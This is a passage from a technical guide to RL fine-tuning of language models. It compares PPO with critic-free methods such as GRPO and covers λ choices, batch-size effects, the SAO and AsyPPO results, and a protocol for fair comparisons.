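5. Measure the mismatch that remains. SWIFT's *Training Inference Mismatch*, a page in a training library's documentation, describes a setting that logs it without changing the training. One of its measures is the effective sample size, $1/\mathbb{E}[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2]$, which is 1 when all the weights are equal. It is 0.96 in the temperature example, so a value that looks high can still hide a bug. Log the largest and smallest weights too.
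6. Take one update and score the batch again. The ratios should move away from their starting values. If they don't, the code is probably reusing stored log-probabilities. If many tokens hit the limit at once, check the learning rate and Adam's ε.
7. Train on a few hundred problems that the model can already solve some of the time. The reward should approach its maximum. If it collapses, try one gradient step per batch, then a different clipping rule.
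8. Start the full run and log the clip fraction, entropy, response length, share of unfinished responses and mismatch. Lambert suggests a clip fraction of 5 to 30 per cent as a rough healthy range, but that applies to runs that reuse their batches. With a single step per batch and recomputed log-probabilities, zero is the correct value.

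## Comparing PPO with critic-free methods fairly

Once the code works, a developer still has to choose between a critic and a group baseline. Published comparisons are often a poor guide because the runs they compare usually differ in more than the baseline.

### How a tuning difference passes for an algorithmic one

Suppose PPO and GRPO can both solve 50 per cent of a test set when well tuned. A team that has used GRPO for months runs it with familiar settings and runs PPO with its library's defaults. GRPO scores 49 per cent and PPO scores 35, so the team reports that GRPO is 14 points better. That figure is accurate for those two runs, but the gap comes mostly from the PPO defaults.

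Tuning one method more than another can make it look better even when the settings tried have no effect. If repeated runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of two runs is on average 0.6 points above the mean, and the best of eight is 1.4 points above it. A team that tries eight settings for its own method and two for the baseline therefore gains about 0.9 points over the baseline just from picking the best run.

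PPO and GRPO also differ in ways that don't depend on the critic. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) lists three: how they handle the KL penalty, how they average the loss, and whether they include an entropy bonus, which PPO often does and GRPO doesn't. A developer can make any of these choices with or without a critic, so comparing a typical PPO run with a typical GRPO run tests four changes together.

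### PPO's result at two values of λ

PPO's performance relative to GRPO can depend on λ. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared the two by training DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion for each token, on competition mathematics. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but came close to it with λ at 1. Both PPO runs used the same model and task, so most of the original gap came from λ.

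The team still prefer GRPO because PPO needs extra memory for the critic and extra runs to find a good λ. The critic's memory use is still a good reason to prefer GRPO, but the tuning runs are a weaker one now that developers know to start long reasoning runs at λ = 1 without searching for a value.

DeepSeek's team also argue that a critic can't predict much from a partial answer, because a model that reasons at length often revises what it wrote. This is a smaller problem than it sounds at λ = 1, where a poor critic adds noise but no bias.

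The small remaining gap may not come from the critic either. DeepSeek's team suggest that PPO's KL penalty, which adds up over the response, may discourage long answers. If both runs kept their usual penalties, the difference between them could explain some of GRPO's lead.

Open-Reasoner-Zero's stable runs with plain PPO at λ = 1 are good evidence that PPO can train a reasoning model without VAPO's additions. They are weaker evidence that the critic helps, because a batch of 8,192 responses leaves little noise for it to remove.

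The ranking varies across other studies. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, Logic-RL found that PPO with λ = 1 clearly beat both GRPO and REINFORCE++, but it trained on only one set of logic puzzles. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) compares the algorithms on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After 250 steps, PPO had a reward of 0.567 and GRPO 0.575, on a scale where accuracy counts for 0.9 and format for 0.1. That difference equals less than one percentage point of accuracy.

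Setting λ to 1 doesn't guarantee a stable run. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a PPO run with λ = 1 on four olympiad problems. The reward stayed at −0.5 throughout, and the returns began to grow exponentially around step 100. At λ = 1 the critic's predictions cancel out of the return, so they shouldn't cause such growth. A rising KL penalty or a numerical error is a more likely cause. The paper's stable runs at lower λ used eight different problems, so they don't show that a lower λ would have prevented the failure.

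Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still used the old default of λ = 0.95 for the PPO baseline in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, with a value-clipping limit of 0.2 and advantages normalized over the batch. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images without contradicting them. On the errors that people find hardest to notice, PPO scored 51.9 per cent and GRPO 51.6.

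These settings are defensible for that experiment. Many of the tasks ask for a yes or no, a choice or a short answer, and in a 20-token answer the final reward still has a weight of 0.38 in the first token's advantage. The team was also testing whether a new reward would help each algorithm, so they matched settings between the old and new rewards rather than between PPO and GRPO. The near tie is therefore weak evidence about how the algorithms compare. The same PPO baseline would probably fail in a project with 8,000-token responses.

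### More than 1,200 matched runs

Wei and colleagues designed *To Critic Or Not To Critic* to avoid most of these problems. Both methods start from the same policy and use the same update rule, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so they differ mainly in how they compute advantages. The researchers did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size (here, the number of rollouts in each policy update).

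Most of the runs used two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. These runs are cheap, so the team could use episodes of 5, 25 and 200 actions, batches of up to 65,536 episodes and five random seeds. The language-model runs covered two harder settings:

- In mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model solved problems in at most 4,096 tokens. The team used three seeds.
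- In terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model ran commands for up to 64 turns, in a context of up to 65,536 tokens. The team used one seed.

PPO used the length-adaptive formula for λ, with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. In a long response, these values give the final reward a weight of at least 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51 respectively in every token's advantage. At α = 0.1, the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's later predictions (heavy *bootstrapping*), while at α = 1.5 they depend largely on the real outcome.

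The table gives average test scores, in per cent. The mathematics scores cover five benchmarks and the terminal scores two.

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
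| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO outperforms GRPO at small batch sizes in both settings. In mathematics, GRPO overtakes the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO at 1,024 rollouts and ties with the other two versions. In the terminal tasks, PPO's lead reaches 5.9 points at 512 rollouts and disappears at 2,048. Testing only at 128 rollouts would therefore lead to a different conclusion than testing only at 2,048.

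The control tasks show the same pattern. On the pendulum, GRPO beats heavily bootstrapped PPO with at least 4 rollouts when an episode has 5 actions, at least 256 when it has 25, and only at 65,536 when it has 200. On the half cheetah with 200 actions, PPO with either of the two higher values of α still beats GRPO at the largest batch. Setting λ to 1 in these tasks gave nearly the same scores as α = 1.5, so a critic can help even if it serves only as a baseline.

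### Bias, noise and the size of the batch

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by the direction of the update. The true policy gradient is the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Each method estimates it from a batch of $B$ rollouts, and the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient measures the quality of the estimate. It is 1 if the two directions agree and 0 if they are unrelated. The expected cosine is approximately

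$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

The *alignment* $c$ is the cosine that the method would reach with unlimited rollouts. It is below 1 if the method is biased, as PPO is when it bootstraps from an inaccurate critic. The *noise scale* $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from one rollout, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the cosine above $c$.

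Invented values show how the ranking can change. Let heavily bootstrapped PPO have a low noise scale and an alignment of 0.9, and let GRPO have no directional bias and four times the noise:

| Rollouts per update | Heavy bootstrapping (c = 0.9, ν = 500) | Light bootstrapping (c = 0.99, ν = 800) | GRPO (c = 1, ν = 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
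| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.986 | 0.990 |

GRPO passes heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of

$$B^* = \frac{c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{GRPO}} - c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{PPO}}}{c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2 - c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2} = \frac{0.81 \times 2000 - 500}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5{,}900.$$

With light bootstrapping, the same formula gives about 58,000, and at that point the two cosines are so close that training would probably end in a tie.

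Longer tasks favor the critic because they make the gradient noisier. Each action adds a random term to the gradient. These terms are uncorrelated, so if the total reward stays between 0 and 1, the bound on the gradient's variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. In the half-cheetah task, GRPO's noise scale rose 28-fold, from 144 to 4,032, as episodes grew 40-fold, from 5 to 200 actions. On the pendulum task, it rose 41-fold.

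The control policies are small enough to test the theory directly. The team estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes and compared each method's batch gradients with it. The formula's predictions had a median error of 0.003 for the half cheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. In the half-cheetah task, PPO's alignment was below GRPO's at every checkpoint from step 500 onward, as the theory requires. But PPO had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so the critic sometimes added bias without reducing noise.

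The team didn't fully test this explanation on language models. GRPO also has a simpler disadvantage in very small batches. At a batch size of 4, it samples two responses to each of two problems. If the policy solves each problem half the time, rewards will be tied within both groups in a quarter of batches, and GRPO learns nothing from those batches. PPO can use each of the four rollouts on a different problem.

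### What the critic costs, and the limits of the study

At small budgets, the critic saves more compute than it uses. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 rollouts matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours to GRPO's 342. The PPO estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. For a developer who trains only once, including all of the pretraining brings the total to about 141 GPU-hours, or 41% of GRPO's.

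The order reversed at 2,048 rollouts, where GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less compute. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 rollouts had the highest test average and used less compute than any run with 4,096.

These figures count the GPU time that an efficient system would need, but not the computers that run the agents' commands. Leaving those out favors large batches, which makes the critic look somewhat less useful than it is when the environment takes a lot of compute to run. The figures also exclude the team's trials of two learning rates and two numbers of updates per batch for the critic, which favors PPO.

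The evidence is stronger for the general pattern than for any one cell of the table. Wei and colleagues count a method as leading if the difference exceeds two standard errors. With three seeds per method, two equally good methods would differ by that much about 12 per cent of the time. In the terminal tasks, the standard errors come from eight evaluations of one trained model, so they leave out variation between training runs. PPO wins all four comparisons at the two smaller batch sizes, but those comparisons rely on only two GRPO runs.

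Larger batches also meant more data, because every run in a setting had the same number of updates. The mathematics runs used from 3,200 to almost 3.3 million rollouts, so the language-model results don't separate the effect of a small batch from that of a small dataset. The policy's learning rate was 0.000001 at every batch size from 4 to 4,096, although the best rate may depend on the batch size and on which of the two methods is used.

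The critics also had access to the reference solution in mathematics and the hidden tests in the terminal tasks. In mathematics, this made their predictions much better near the end of a response but changed test scores by no more than 0.3 points. The team reports no terminal run without the hidden tests, so developers whose tasks lack such tests can't count on the same lead.

### One rollout per prompt in SAO

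SAO, the critic-based method behind GLM-5.2's agent training, uses batches of 128 rollouts. Based on the results above, a critic should have a clear advantage at that size. It does seem to have one, but the advantage is much smaller than in SAO's headline figures.

A single attempt per prompt gives a noisy update unless the critic is accurate, so Hou and colleagues put most of their effort into the critic:

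- The critic takes two training steps for each step of the policy, so that it can keep up as the policy changes.
- During reinforcement learning the critic's attention layers stay frozen, because the team traced its largest gradients to them. The other layers keep learning.
- Value pretraining uses a large set of rollouts.
- GAE skips text that the agent didn't write. If the critic predicts 0.5 at the last token of a command and 0.7 at the agent's first token after seeing the output, then δ is 0.2, and the tokens of the output itself play no part.

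SAO also changes the policy update by applying IcePop-style masking based on the sampler's recorded probabilities. In the mathematics runs, it kept tokens with ratios between 0.7 and 6. The team calls this direct double-sided importance sampling, and it works equally well with a group baseline.

They therefore also tested it with GRPO. The runs trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve math problems with Python, and GRPO used 16 prompts with 8 responses each to reach the same batch size. The fourth row of the table appears to be SAO without the improvements to the critic's training.

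| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model before RL | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's token rule | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO with the token rule only | 94.2 | 71.5 | 86.7 | 71.3 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

SAO beats ordinary GRPO by 12 to 20 points, but ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so its scores come from a much shorter run. Adding the rule for discarding tokens to GRPO closes 65 to 80 per cent of the gap, leaving SAO about 4 points ahead on every benchmark. Most of SAO's gain therefore comes from that rule, though a reader who compared only the second and last rows would wrongly attribute it to the critic and single rollouts.

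The remaining 4 points are still worth having, but they took a long run to appear, as SAO and the improved GRPO performed about equally until roughly step 400. On the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, the same base model solved 23.0 per cent before training, 27.0 per cent after training with the improved GRPO, and 29.8 per cent after training with SAO, which is 14 more problems than with the improved GRPO.

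Removing parts of SAO gave less consistent results. Using one critic step per batch instead of two lowered the score by 2.3 points on AIME and 5.0 on BeyondAIME. Training all of the critic's layers, instead of freezing attention, lowered it by 6.7 points on AIME but only 0.3 on BeyondAIME. The team averaged scores over many evaluation attempts but reported no repeated training runs, so the value of freezing attention is uncertain. The extra critic step has somewhat better support.

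In this setting, the team tried replacing the critic with a baseline that takes less compute, the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt. This failed, and the policy scored 79.8 on AIME, slightly below the supervised model it started from. In the older RLHF runs of *Back to Basics*, a moving average had worked about as well as a critic. One possible reason is that eight past rewards for one prompt span many versions of a fast-changing policy.

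The critic also allows training when the policy can't sample a group of responses to the same prompt. In a simulated writing service, the policy got one attempt per prompt, and a judge model rewarded one style, then switched to another without warning. SAO adapted to each switch faster than a method that used a moving average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the previous style. Hou and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not carry over to smaller models, ordinary RLHF or tasks with shorter rollouts.

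### Cheaper critics

Most of the comparisons above assume a critic about as large as the policy. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando Ceron and colleagues) instead uses several small critics, each trained on a separate part of the prompts. The critics make different mistakes, so combining their predictions reduces the error. At an estimated 16 bytes per parameter, two 1-billion-parameter critics would need 32 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer values, compared with 224 GB for one 14-billion-parameter critic.

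The method, AsyPPO, also uses the spread of the critics' value estimates to adjust the policy update. Where the estimates are close, it leaves the token's advantage out of the update, on the theory that the policy has little to learn there. Where they differ widely, it excludes the token from the entropy bonus, so the policy isn't rewarded for random choices in states the critics can't evaluate reliably.

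AsyPPO improved on classic PPO by more than 6 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and by about 3 per cent with the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. These gains combine the effects of smaller critics, several critics and two new masks. They support the claim that a critic can be much smaller than the policy without harming the result, but a test of critic size alone would have to keep the masks fixed. If small critics do work as well as full-sized ones, they reduce GRPO's compute advantage at large batch sizes, which comes partly from not training a second full-sized model.

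### Tricks that depend on the set-up

*SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why a recipe's parts should be tested separately and on more than one task. It builds on SPO, a critic-free method that makes a single new attempt at each task and uses a record of past successes on that task as the baseline. SPO weights every attempt equally when it normalizes advantages, but its loss weights every token equally, so longer attempts count more. If a success with an advantage of 1 has 100 tokens and a failure with an advantage of −1 has 900, the average advantage is 0 over attempts but −0.8 over tokens, and the update is mostly negative.

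SPO++ computes the mean and standard deviation over tokens. It also changes how it weights older results in its record of successes and how tightly the loss limits negative advantages. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the full recipe raised the average reward during training by 19.0 points for a 0.8-billion-parameter model and by 15.9 points for a 2-billion-parameter model. On mathematics with Python, the gain was only 2.5 points.

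To find the cause, the team repeated the ALFWorld runs with the old normalization and everything else unchanged. Over three seeds, normalizing over tokens was better by 10.7 points (standard deviation 4.0). All the other changes together improved on SPO by 2.3 points (standard deviation 9.7), so their benefit could be due to chance. This ablation isolates one detail well, but it used a tiny model and ran for ten training steps.

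Short tests can favour the wrong batch size. Wei and colleagues report that ScaleRL, which used much larger runs, found that larger batches learn more slowly at first but reach a higher final score. Suppose scores start at zero. With a small batch, the score levels off at 50 and gets 63 per cent of the way there in 100 steps. With a large batch, it levels off at 60 but takes 200 steps to get 63 per cent of the way. At step 100, the small batch scores 32 and the large batch 24. The large batch takes the lead around step 320 and ends 10 points ahead. A developer who stops every trial at step 100 will choose the wrong batch size, and may then choose the wrong baseline for it.

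### A test protocol

A developer who wants to know whether a critic would help on a particular task can run a test along these lines:

1. Keep the policy's side of the training identical. Both methods should start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, reward, clipping or masking rule, KL term and loss averaging. SAO's results show that the masking rule alone can matter more than the critic.
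2. Compare at least three ways of computing advantages: a group baseline, a critic with λ = 1 and a critic with a lower or length-adaptive λ. The first two show whether the critic is a better baseline. The last two show whether bootstrapping helps.
3. Give each method the same number of tuning runs, and choose settings on validation problems. Tune the policy's learning rate for all three. Then tune the critic's learning rate and its number of steps per batch, and the number of responses per group for GRPO. Train the chosen versions again with new seeds, so that a lucky tuning run doesn't count as a result.
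4. Use at least three batch sizes, such as 128, 512 and 2,048 rollouts, including the one planned for the real run. Compare the methods after equal numbers of updates and again after equal numbers of rollouts, because a larger batch uses more data per update.
5. Repeat the comparison on short and long tasks, or with two length limits. Log how many responses reach the limit, since a method may lose points there for reasons unrelated to its advantages.
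6. Test new details one at a time. Add each to the plain recipe, and also remove it from the full one. If a detail helps in only one of these tests, its benefit depends on the rest of the recipe.
7. Decide in advance how small a difference matters, and choose the number of seeds accordingly. If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$ and the smallest interesting difference is $d$, each method needs about $8s^2/d^2$ seeds for that difference to equal two standard errors. In the mathematics runs of Wei and colleagues, $s$ was about 1 point with 4 rollouts per update and at most 0.35 with 1,024 or more. Detecting half a point would take about 32 seeds in the first case and 4 in the second.
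8. Add up the whole cost, including critic pretraining, tuning runs and the machines that run tools or tests. Plot the score against this cost and continue until the curves have nearly flattened. If the budget allows only a shorter run, compare the methods at that budget and don't extrapolate beyond it.

Many teams can't afford the full test. The most useful reduced version compares GRPO with a critic at λ = 1, using the same update rule, the planned batch size, and as many seeds as the budget allows. The critic is the better first guess if one rollout takes hours or the batch has to be small. If rollouts are quick and a batch can hold a thousand or more of them, GRPO is the simpler starting point.
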